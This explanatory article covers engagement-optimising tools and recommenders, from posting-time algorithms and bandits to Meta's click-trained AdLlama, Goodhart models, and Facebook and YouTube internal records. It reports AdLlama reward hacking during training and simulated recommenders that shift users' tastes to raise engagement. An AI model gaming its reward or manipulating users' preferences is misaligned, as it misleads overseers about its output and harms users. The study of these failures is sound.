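RedQueen tracks a number r for each follower, which is how many newer posts from other accounts sit above the account's latest post. At the top of the feed, r is zero. The algorithm chooses a posting rate u, the expected number of posts per hour, that minimises the expected total over time of

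½ × s × r² + ½ × q × u².

The first term penalises a low position, and s is larger at times when the follower's attention matters more. The second penalises posting too often, and q sets how heavily. Posting moves the account from position r to the top, and in the mathematical solution the value of that move is proportional to r. RedQueen raises the posting rate until the cost of posting more matches this value, which gives

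u = √(s ÷ q) × r.

If √(s ÷ q) is 0.1 per hour, an account with five newer posts above its own should post at a rate of 0.5 per hour, or once every two hours on average. An account whose post is at the top should wait. If the account has several followers, RedQueen adds up the rates calculated for each one. It can start a random timer whenever a competing post arrives and publish when the first timer runs out, so it doesn't need to forecast when other people will post.

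Zarezade and colleagues tested RedQueen by replaying two months of Twitter data from 2009 for 2,000 randomly chosen users. It made about as many posts as the users had, but kept their latest posts at the top 3.5 times as long on average. The average position number fell by 72%. For one user studied closely, though, the average position improved only from 698th to 389th, still further down than almost anyone would scroll. The replay couldn't show whether better positions brought more reactions.

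The method assumes that feeds show the newest post first. *Smart broadcasting* (Karimi, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2016), whose method RedQueen improved on, made a similar assumption and noted that it didn't hold for Facebook. It no longer holds for most large feeds. X marks down an account's later posts in the same feed, so posting again to regain the top could even be counterproductive there.

### Promotion by the platform

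On a ranked feed, the recommender also confounds the tool's data, because it sets each post's position. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky, analysed about 160,000 likes and 41,000 reposts and found that the rates of both depended strongly on how high a post appeared.

If a platform starts promoting video in the same week that the charity posts videos on Friday evenings, the tool will attribute the extra engagement to the Friday timing. Dividing reactions by reach can also make a successful post look weak. When a recommender shows a post to strangers as well as followers, more people may react in total, but strangers may be less likely to react than followers. A tool that ranks by engagement rate could then place the charity's most widely read post near the bottom.

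### A/B tests and bandits

An A/B test deals with confounding by assigning options at random. The charity could write each post first and then choose its time slot at random, so that stories and appeals would spread across the slots. It can't easily test two versions of the text this way, because the platform usually decides which followers see an ordinary post.

Advertising systems have more control. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta feature called Multiple Text Options. An advertiser submits several versions of an ad's text, and Meta automatically tests them to find the one that engages people most. The paper doesn't name the algorithm Meta uses.

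Bandit algorithms are the standard way to combine testing with choosing a winner. They are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler faces a similar problem in trying to find the best machine while paying for every pull. Suppose the charity shows two ad texts 1,000 times each, and the first gets 10 clicks and the second gets 15. An A/B test would keep showing each text half of the time. A simple bandit might show the second text 90% of the time and the first 10%. If the true click rates are 1% and 1.5%, the next 10,000 views will produce about 145 clicks with the bandit and 125 with the even split.

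The drawback is slower learning about the text with fewer clicks. A difference between 10 and 15 clicks can easily arise by chance, and if the first text is actually better, the bandit will take longer to detect this. More cautious versions start by splitting views almost equally and shift them only as evidence builds.

### Repeating winners

A tool that always recommends the current leader is a bandit algorithm that has stopped exploring. In the charity's data, the leading slot starts at about 3.8%. As new posts arrive, its average falls towards the true 3% until it is below that of the runner-up, which started at about 3.35%. The tool then switches, and the runner-up's average falls too. The tool never returns to the slot that started at 2.2%, so that slot's average never changes. The same would happen if that slot were the charity's best and its eight posts had been unlucky. X's recommender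 has the same problem with posts that it underrates and doesn't show.

Short time windows change the problem but don't remove it. If the charity moves all its posts to one slot, that slot will supply all the data in Hootsuite's 30-day window after a month and in Sprout's 16-week window after about four months. The makers don't explain how they score hours when an account no longer posts.

The same pattern affects formats and topics. A newspaper that posts a rescue clip every afternoon will soon have precise figures for rescue clips but only a few old figures for water reports. It won't discover that a clearer headline or a map would have drawn readers to the water report. Buffer plans to tell customers when their best-performing type of content has changed, "before you spend another week posting the wrong thing". With this wording, Buffer treats a post with low engagement as a mistake.

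Exploring need not lower engagement much. Suppose the tool has correctly identified a slot that is half a point better than the other four. Choosing at random among all five slots for one post in five would lower the charity's average engagement rate by about 0.08 points. Automation could make this easy, since Social News Desk's Autopilot can already set an account's posting times and frequency. Its maker doesn't say whether it ever tries an hour that looks unpromising.

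### Prompting a language model with past successes

Newer tools use an account's results to suggest the text as well. Sprout Social's *How do I use Generate Posts by AI Assist?* describes a feature that sends the account's 20 text posts with the most engagement from the past year to a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The model writes new posts in the account's style, and a person can edit them before publishing. Hootsuite advertises a similar tool, OwlyWriter, which identifies an account's best posts and reworks them to be published again. Buffer's *Analytics that show you your next move* describes a connection that lets assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT look up an account's top posts and best times to post.

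Prompting doesn't train the model. The examples affect what it writes for this request but don't change its internal numbers. Sprout also says that customers' data doesn't train Claude.

A model that is given only successful posts will find it hard to infer why they succeeded. If 18 of the charity's 20 best posts begin with a question, the model will probably begin its own posts that way. But if nine in ten of the charity's other posts also begin with a question, the opening doesn't explain why the top 20 did better. The top 20 will also include posts that did well because of a news event or a push from the recommender. Any imitations that succeed can enter next year's top 20, while the tool learns nothing about kinds of post it never suggests.

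### AdLlama: training on clicks

Meta has trained a language model on the results of past ads. Its Text Generation feature, launched in November 2023, suggests several rewrites of an advertiser's text, and the advertiser can choose up to five to run, edit them or ignore them. The feature first used a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (internal numbers), which Meta had trained to imitate rewritten ads. Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, then built a successor called AdLlama, whose training rewarded text that a second model predicted people would click on.

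The data came from Multiple Text Options, where advertisers had submitted several human-written texts for the same ad. The researchers paired versions that had the same image, title and targeting but different main text, and labelled the text with the higher click-through rate as the preferred one. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Meta had shown at least 2,000 times, which gave about 7 million pairs.

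From these pairs they trained a reward model, a model that scores text and whose scores then guide the training of a text generator. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that text 1 beats text 2 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score₁ − score₂)).

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises a text's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that texts that won in the past get a higher predicted chance of winning. The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of the pairs it had not trained on, compared with 50% for guessing.

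That modest figure partly reflects noisy data. A text with a true click-through rate of 3% gets about 60 clicks from 2,000 views, give or take 8 by chance, so some of the texts labelled as winners were just lucky. The two texts in a pair may also have reached different kinds of people, because Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in clicks directly to the text, which is justified only if Meta showed both texts to similar people.

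The researchers next used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. AdLlama received existing ads and wrote new versions, and training adjusted it to maximise the average of

reward score − β × (distance from a reference model) − α × (length of the text).

The second term discourages AdLlama from drifting too far from the word choices of a fixed reference model. The researchers added the third because AdLlama tended to write overly long texts. The numbers α and β set the strength of the two penalties.

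Even with these penalties, the text became irrelevant or repetitive after a certain number of training steps while its reward score kept rising, an example of Goodhart's law. The researchers attributed this to the model exploiting flaws in the reward model, known as reward hacking. They therefore used a small number of human judgements and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose a version from earlier in the training.

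Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks, from 16 February to 25 April 2024, on 34,849 advertisers in the United States. It randomly gave about half of them AdLlama and the others an improved imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.0296), roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%, or two more clicks per thousand views. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 13%, so the trial is evidence of an improvement, but the size of that improvement is uncertain. Without statistical adjustment, the rates were 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% with the imitation model, a rise of about 13%.

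Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, about 19.9 each compared with 16.8 in the comparison group, while the number of ads stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked its suggestions better. More variations also give Meta's delivery system more texts to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may have come from the wider choice, even if the average text was no better. Since the comparison group also had an AI tool, the trial doesn't show whether AdLlama does better than human writers.

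In a footnote, the paper calls clicks a proxy for the real goal, purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal. It describes the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment but does not report any sales data. The trial also did not measure whether the ads were accurate or whether the people who clicked benefited from doing so, and the training objective has no term for either.

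Earlier research gives a reason to check accuracy. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising*, a survey by Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang (2023), describes a 2021 system that also learned from advertising performance. Its designers added a penalty for attractive phrases that the source material didn't support, such as "free shipping" and "official site". When they removed the penalty, the share of ads with unsupported claims rose significantly.

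## Formal models of optimising a proxy

AdLlama's reward score kept rising during training after its text had started to get worse. Formal models help explain when to expect this by showing what happens to the outcome a platform wants when it selects for engagement instead.

### Engagement as value plus appeal

The simplest model divides a post's engagement, E, into two parts:

E = V + A.

V is the post's value, under any chosen definition of "good". A is the appeal it gets from anything else, such as a teasing headline or a cute animal photo. Suppose that V and A each follow a bell curve centred on zero across posts, so a post of average value has V = 0. The platform can measure E but not V.

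With bell curves, a post's expected value is proportional to its engagement. The ratio is the covariance of V and E divided by the variance of E. (A variance is a squared standard deviation, and a covariance is the correlation between two quantities multiplied by both of their standard deviations.) Since E contains V, the covariance of V and E is var V + cov(V, A). A post with engagement e therefore has an expected value of

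e × (var V + cov(V, A)) ÷ var E.

Now suppose the platform picks the most engaging post from a pool of 100. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so if V has a standard deviation of 1, a platform that could pick by value would get a post worth about 2.5. The table shows the expected value when the platform picks by engagement instead.

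| Appeal (A) | Value per unit of engagement | Top post of 10 | Top post of 100 | Top post of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1, unrelated to value | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Standard deviation 3, unrelated to value | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Standard deviation 2, correlation with value −0.6 | −0.08 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

When appeal is unrelated to value and varies as much, the platform gets about 70% of the value it could have had. When appeal varies three times as much as value, the platform gets about a third. That is still better than a random pick, which averages 0, and a larger pool still increases the value it gets.

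In the bottom row, valuable posts tend to be dull. The covariance of V and A is −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2, so the covariance of V and E is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The variance of E is 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6, so the top post of 100 has an engagement of about 4.0 and an expected value of 4.0 × (−0.2 ÷ 2.6), or about −0.3. A random post would be better, and searching a larger pool lowers the expected value further. With these standard deviations, this happens only when the correlation is below −0.5, so a mild tendency for valuable posts to be dull wouldn't be enough.

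The losses in the upper two rows are examples of what *Embedded Agency* (2019), following Manheim and Garrabrant, calls regressional Goodhart, which occurs when a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. The suggested cure is to discount the proxy by the right amount. The discount has to differ between kinds of post, because applying the same discount to every post doesn't change the order of the feed. If animal clips gain 0.1 of value per unit of engagement and council reports gain 0.5, a report with an engagement of 2 should rank above a clip with an engagement of 6. To know these rates, the platform needs evidence about value other than engagement.

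### Extreme scores

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that the same ratio holds when a platform keeps only posts above a very high score. They assume that value varies more than appeal, so the covariance can never be negative enough to outweigh the variance of V, which rules out the harmful case. As the cutoff increases, the value of the selected posts keeps rising, but the correlation between engagement and value among them falls towards zero, so engagement hardly helps to rank them against each other. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

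With bell curves, a platform could also detect the harmful case before optimising any harder. In that case, engagement and value have a correlation of about −0.12 across all posts, so a survey about ordinary posts could reveal the problem.

This safeguard disappears if appeal has a heavy tail, meaning enormous values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a proxy whose error is unrelated to the goal. If the error has a heavier tail than the goal, a proxy that correlates well with the goal overall can correlate negatively with it among the top scores. They suggest that even with an overall correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive. X shows 35 posts out of a few thousand, which is closer to 1%.

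Whether appeal on social media has such a tail is an empirical question that the proofs don't address. A predicted probability can't exceed 1, which limits how extreme most terms in a feed's score can be. Share counts have no such limit, because early reactions compound. Planning tools learn from those counts, so they may be more exposed to this problem than feeds are.

### Users who stay longer than they want

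The algebra doesn't specify where appeal comes from. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute it to the user's impulsive side, and compare the platform to a party host refilling the chips.

In their model, a user looks at one item after another. Each item is worth v to the reflective side for as long as it wants more, and takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective side wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the impulsive side takes each next one with probability p, which the paper calls the content's moreishness. On average,

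items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p).

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The reflective side wants 10 items on average, for a net benefit of 5. If the platform makes its content more moreish and p rises from 0 to 0.8, the user views 14 items, but the four extra ones are unwanted and the benefit falls to 1. If the platform instead finds content that holds the reflective side's interest for 14 items, the benefit rises to 7, but the platform records 14 items in both cases.

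If the platform can change only moreishness, engagement peaks at the point where the user gets nothing from the visit, which is 15 items in the example. With any more moreishness, the user foresees that the visit won't be worth making and stays away. A platform running one experiment after another would see engagement rise steadily until the user quit. Real users differ, so they would presumably quit at different points, making the losses harder to notice.

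Engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse. A user who wants to fix a tap may sit through a series of long videos when one short video would have been enough. The series holds the user's interest for longer, but each video is worth less. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content isn't the most useful, it is either more moreish than the most useful content or holds interest for longer while providing less value per item.

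In this model, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best available outcome under strict conditions, where no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. A platform could check for moreishness by asking users how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish, and the platform could help people stop.

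The model assumes that the reflective side's wishes are the user's real ones, that users can predict the value of a visit, including the part they won't control, and that the ranking doesn't affect the supply of content.

### Creators who choose between quality and clickbait

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let the supply respond. Two or more creators each make one post and decide how much quality and how many tricks, such as sensational wording, to put into it. In the paper's main example,

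engagement = quality + tricks

creator's cost = quality + γ × tricks

user's benefit = quality − tricks ÷ t + α.

Because γ is below 1, tricks take less effort than quality. A user with a higher t tolerates tricks better, and α is what a post is worth if its creator made no effort. The platform recommends the most engaging post that wouldn't leave the user worse off than looking at nothing, and that post's creator earns 1.

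Suppose t and α are both 1 and γ is 0.1. A creator can add one unit of tricks before users start to refuse the post. To add another half unit of tricks, the creator has to compensate with half a unit of quality. The resulting post has an engagement of 2, costs 0.65 to make and gives the user a benefit of zero. Quality and tricks therefore rise together, so a well-researched article can have a silly headline.

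With identical users and a positive α, engagement-based ranking leaves users worse off than random recommendations. Under random selection, creators gain nothing from effort, so they make plain posts worth 1 to the user. Under engagement-based ranking, they compete until their tricks cancel most or all of the benefit to users. The result holds only if effortless posts have some value. If α is zero or negative, users get nothing under either system.

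When all users are alike, the average quality of what they view falls as tricks take more effort, because creators still need the tricks to win and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would waste less effort finding out what works. From the user's point of view, this is a weak argument for releases like X's. In the example, when tricks take no effort and quality is at its highest, creators add tricks until the user's benefit is zero.

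Engagement-based ranking may not even maximise engagement. If users differ widely in their tolerance for tricks, each creator aims at a small group, has little to gain and so makes little effort. Immorlica and colleagues give a case where ranking by quality would produce more engagement. This can't happen when users are identical. They also find cases with two groups of fairly similar users where engagement-based ranking leaves people better off than random recommendations. These results assume that tricks gain engagement with less effort than quality does. Creators have less reason to use teasers if a careful report takes little more effort, or if users punish teasers heavily.

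The paper's check against real data adds little. It uses the Twitter survey by Milli and colleagues, measures tricks by the anger in a tweet and quality by the number of likes, and finds weak positive correlations of 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But likes are themselves an engagement signal, so the result would look the same if angry tweets simply attracted more likes.

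### Likes from people with strong views

Engagement can also mislead because some people react far more than others. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, model a platform that ranks news by popularity. A click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a like or share adds a further η, a weight the platform sets. People click more on articles near the top and mostly prefer those on their own side. They like or share only articles close to their own view, and people with more extreme views do this more often.

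Suppose 100 people read a moderate article and 30 of them like it, while 80 read a more extreme one and 40 like it. If likes add nothing to an article's score, the moderate article leads by 100 to 80. If each like counts as much as 100 reads (η = 100), the extreme article leads by 4,080 to 3,100. It then moves up the ranking, more people see it, and some who would have read the moderate article read the extreme one instead.

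Germano and colleagues show that a higher η increases engagement, but also moves the average article people read further from the truth and widens the gap between what the two sides read. When they raised η from 0 to 100 in simulations, the average distance from the truth rose from 2.4 to 3.6. They propose taxing platforms for each like or share, which would make a lower η more profitable.

The result depends on people with extreme views reacting more often than moderates. If moderates react just as often, a higher η still increases engagement but reduces misinformation and polarization, because more people are near the middle and their likes dominate. Germano and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bakshy and colleagues of over 10 million American Facebook users, which found that sharing was concentrated at the political extremes for national news and politics but not for sport or entertainment.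 The same weight on likes could therefore do harm in election news but not in match reports.

The claim about misinformation also assumes that the truth lies near the middle of public opinion, so in this model an extreme article is false by construction. Germano and colleagues note that the results may change if the truth is far from the centre. The claim about polarization depends less on this assumption. Their proofs also treat an article's average position as depending linearly on its popularity, an approximation that their simulations support.

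In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism on people. They first showed 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of ten articles about the same event, on four contentious topics. Moving an article up one place made a click about 9% more likely. After reading, about half of the participants with strong views said they would like or share the article, compared with 30% to 40% of the others. This supports the premise that people with strong views engage more, though the gap is modest.

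They then recruited 1,534 people for lists that changed as participants used them. Some lists ranked articles by everyone's clicks. Others used η = 100 and had separate rankings for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants. In the lists with separate rankings, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and 15% to 20% less on centrist ones. Centrist participants' clicks didn't change significantly.

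The experiment changed the weight on likes and the personalisation together, so it can't show how much of this came from the likes. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations, personalisation had the stronger effect. The experiment had only three independent lists for each topic and type of ranking, too few for a significance test that treats each list as one observation. It measured clicks, not accuracy or attitudes, so it didn't test the prediction about misinformation.

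It also hid like and share counts, which real feeds display. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) showed 204 people articles with random like and share counts. The articles with the most likes received 21% of clicks and those with the fewest received 7.2%. The gap between the top and bottom of the list was smaller (17.8% and 7.8%). The researchers had exaggerated the differences between counts, but visible counts would probably still strengthen the feedback, because popularity would attract clicks directly as well as through a higher position.

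### Recommenders that change what users want

The models so far assume that each user's preferences stay the same. If content can change them, a recommender can also increase engagement by making its users easier to please. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, demonstrated this with simulated users whose tastes drifted towards the content they expected to see. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

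The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise total engagement over a sequence of recommendations. They scored each against users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Users' tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
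| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users' tastes to a predictable region, where they liked content that they would originally have rated slightly below zero. The penalised version got somewhat less engagement but did far better on the other two scores, partly because its training rewarded them directly. Optimising for engagement needs no such penalty where tastes are stable, or where no taste yields more engagement than another.

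The result shows only that the incentive can exist. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a recommender trained for long-term results would act on it, and noted that nobody had yet measured how often recommenders influence users this way in practice. Platforms including YouTube and Meta have worked on training recommenders for long-term results. X's published formula has no term for how a post will change the user, but a company that keeps whichever settings bring users back could still favour changes in users' tastes without planning to.

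In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked which of a person's preferences a system should satisfy. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but seeing one would make him a believer who enjoys them. His satisfaction is −100 for the first one and +100 for each later one, so the total is positive after three. A system that maximises this total will convert him, although he would have objected beforehand.

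Using Bob's initial preferences avoids this but creates a different problem. If he already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his tastes, it will keep supplying them, even if he would otherwise have come to doubt them. The researchers compared eight such objectives and found that each either encouraged unwanted influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. Planning less far ahead removed some incentives to influence people but could create others. We also can't tell from the mathematics which Bob is right, because the same numbers could describe someone learning to love a difficult kind of music, in which case the influence would look like education.

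### Applying the models to real feeds

The size of these failures on a real feed depends on quantities that the models assume, and changing one of them can reverse the result. If appeal has a standard deviation of 2, the top post of 100 has a value of about −0.3 when the correlation between appeal and value is −0.6, and about 0.3 when it is −0.4. No published ranking code contains that correlation, and it probably differs between topics and between groups of users.

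The models' results also can't be added together. Kleinberg and colleagues keep the supply of content fixed, Immorlica and colleagues keep users' tastes fixed, and Germano and colleagues keep both fixed. On a real platform both change at once, and the changes could offset each other. For example, users who learn to recognise teasers would make tricks less profitable for creators. Real platforms also don't maximise likes and viewing time alone. X applies penalties and filters, which could remove much of the worst content or very little of it.

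A platform could estimate some of the missing quantities by asking users about posts with high and low engagement. Those answers would describe the posts creators make and the tastes users have under the current ranking. If the platform changed the ranking, both could change, and the estimate might no longer hold.

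## What company records show about changing the metric

Facebook and YouTube have both replaced the measure that their recommenders optimise. Their tests can measure quantities that the formal models only assume, and some of the results are public because employees leaked documents, lawyers obtained them for trials, or the companies described their work.

Each route to publication favours some documents. Leakers tend to choose memos that raise an alarm, lawyers choose exhibits that help their side, and companies prefer to publish improvements. Gizmodo, which released a set of Facebook's internal papers on ranking, called them "unfiltered, if fragmented". A memo may also quote a result without giving the comparison group or the size of the test. Like case reports in medicine, these records can give the first good description of a problem but can't show how common it is.

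### Facebook's new goal in 2018

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product managers would change their goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. The fullest account of the change is *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on leaked documents.

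In internal memos, staff gave a second reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people had been writing fewer original posts for years, and staff feared users might eventually leave. The two motives are compatible, since people who enjoy talking to friends on Facebook are also likely to come back. But the fear of losing users gave the company a reason to judge the change by engagement, regardless of its effect on well-being.

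Facebook called the new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The company awarded points for each interaction and arranged the feed to produce as many points as possible.

| Interaction | Points in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked weights, lists a comment as worth 15 to 30 points, depending on its length.

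Staff had little time to choose these numbers. CNN Business quotes a question in an internal note from December 2017 about how the team could use "rigorous research and science" to weigh a like against a comment in little more than a month. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that a significant amount of internal and external research had led to the metric, and that the company had tested several versions before launch.

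Suppose the regional newspaper posts clear advice about the lead in the estate's water and gets 400 likes, worth 400 points. It then posts a question about who is to blame, and 20 residents write long comments insulting each other. At 30 points each, the comments are worth 600 points. The metric rewards the effort of writing, which reasonably suggests that people care about a subject but is a poor guide to whether their conversation was pleasant or useful.

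### What staff and publishers reported

The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. In tests from August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Comments fell more slowly than before, and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to one memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

Other results were worse. Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. Hagey and Horwitz don't report how many, or whether users on the old ranking said the same, so the surveys suggest a problem but don't measure the effect of the change. A team of data scientists wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on political and news content in particular. Researchers also wrote that misinformation, toxicity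 and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new ranking favoured.

Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official in autumn 2018 about a BuzzFeed post listing things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Even at 15 points each, the comments counted as much as 240,000 likes before Facebook's adjustments, so people who commented to object to the post helped promote it. Peretti added that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", while news videos and articles about self-care had trouble reaching people.

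BuzzFeed had its own reason to complain, because its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. ABC News lost 12%, Breitbart 46% and the local forum site Topix 53%. Facebook had warned publishers to expect losses, because posts from friends would take up more of the feed. Losing space may itself have pushed some publishers towards sensational posts, so it isn't possible to separate that pressure in the records from the effect of the weights on comments and reshares.

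Political parties gave Facebook's researchers similar accounts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and attributed this to the new ranking. Parties in Spain said they had learnt that harsh attacks got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid them, but "ultimately 'you use what works'".

These accounts fit the model by Immorlica and colleagues, in which creators add tricks when the ranking rewards doing so. But they are self-reports from unnamed parties that would rather blame Facebook than themselves. Researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India, so the pattern is less likely to be just one party's excuse. Still, Facebook's report doesn't establish how widespread the shift was. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15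 months. That period began with clashes over Catalan independence, which would probably have led to more insults under any ranking.

### The angry reaction

Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as five likes since 2017. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that the company chose the higher value because a reaction suggested a post had made a greater emotional impression. One employee soon warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, according to Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'*.

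By November 2019, an internal study quoted by Canal Meio had found that the angry, "haha" and "wow" reactions seemed more frequent on political misinformation, low-quality news and anti-vaccine posts than on other political and health content. This is a difference in averages, and a resident might also react angrily to an accurate report about lead in the water. A ranking that ignores the angry reaction loses some evidence that people think the report matters.

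Facebook gradually reduced the weights, and by September 2020 an emoji reaction was worth between 0 and 2 points, depending on the emoji. Facebook eventually cut the angry reaction's weight to zero. *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blog post about the Washington Post's reporting, says this had no effect on engagement. If so, Facebook could have made the change years earlier with little loss of engagement. The effect may have been too small for the company's test to detect, but even then the weight had been of little benefit to the business.

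### Predicted reshares

The reward for reshares was harder to remove. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Staff later focused on a part of the ranking called "downstream MSI", which raised a post in a user's feed if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again.

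Suppose the model predicts that a resident will pass on a rumour that the council hid the lead results, and that the resident's friends will argue about it. Downstream MSI would rank the rumour higher in the resident's feed because of that predicted argument. X's published formula counts only the viewer's own predicted reactions.

Early tests showed that reducing this component for political and health information also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change. After briefing Zuckerberg, she wrote to colleagues that he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

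Companies often set a guardrail metric, which must not worsen, so that raising the main metric doesn't cause harm elsewhere. Here engagement was the guardrail, and it limited a change meant to reduce harm. Zuckerberg had presented the 2018 change as sacrificing engagement for well-being, yet two years later an expected loss of MSI was enough to block a wider fix. The memo is Stepanov's summary of a meeting, and Hagey and Horwitz don't report how large a loss staff expected, so it is hard to judge whether the refusal was reasonable. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

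Facebook conceded part of the criticism. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the company had a team to find and reduce such problems. He also said the downsides of engagement-based metrics had come to outweigh the benefits for sensitive topics such as politics. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions" and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is probably right, but staff had made a narrower claim in their memos, that the ranking rewarded divisive posts and that publishers responded by making more of them.

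### YouTube's move from clicks to satisfaction

YouTube has changed its objective at least twice. In 2012 it switched from clicks to watch time, which made misleading thumbnails much less rewarding because a viewer who opens such a video and leaves after five seconds adds almost no watch time.

Watch time then became a company-wide target. In a 2026 trial in Los Angeles, lawyers showed jurors an early YouTube "Big Hairy Audacious Goal" of more than 1 billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016 (Daily Journal, *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million*, 2026). An hour that a viewer later regretted would count towards this target as much as an hour spent learning to fix a tap.

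Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, described the company's remedy in a 2021 blog post, *On YouTube's Recommendation System*. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they watched from one to five stars, and counts their viewing time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. A model predicts how everyone else would rate the videos they watch.

Someone who believes in a miracle cure may still give a false video about it five stars. YouTube addressed this separately in January 2019, when it announced that it would recommend fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways.

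The evidence for YouTube is weaker than for Facebook because much of it is the company's own account of problems it says it has addressed. YouTube hasn't published how much weight it gives predicted satisfaction relative to clicks and watch time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ranking has changed.

### Engagement goals in court

American lawsuits over addictive design have made more internal documents public. A document admitted as an exhibit is good evidence that someone at the company wrote it. A judge or jury has to decide whether it describes company policy and whether that policy harmed anyone, and several cases ended before that happened.

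| Case | Outcome | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| One user against Meta and Google, Los Angeles | In March 2026 a jury found both companies negligent and awarded $6 million | Both filed notices of appeal in July |
| New Mexico against Meta | A jury imposed $375 million in March 2026, and a judge added $567 million in August | Meta said it would appeal |
| California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey against Meta, Oakland | $17 billion settlement with 47 states in August 2026 | No verdict to appeal |
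| Tennessee against Meta | Settlement in August 2026 | None |

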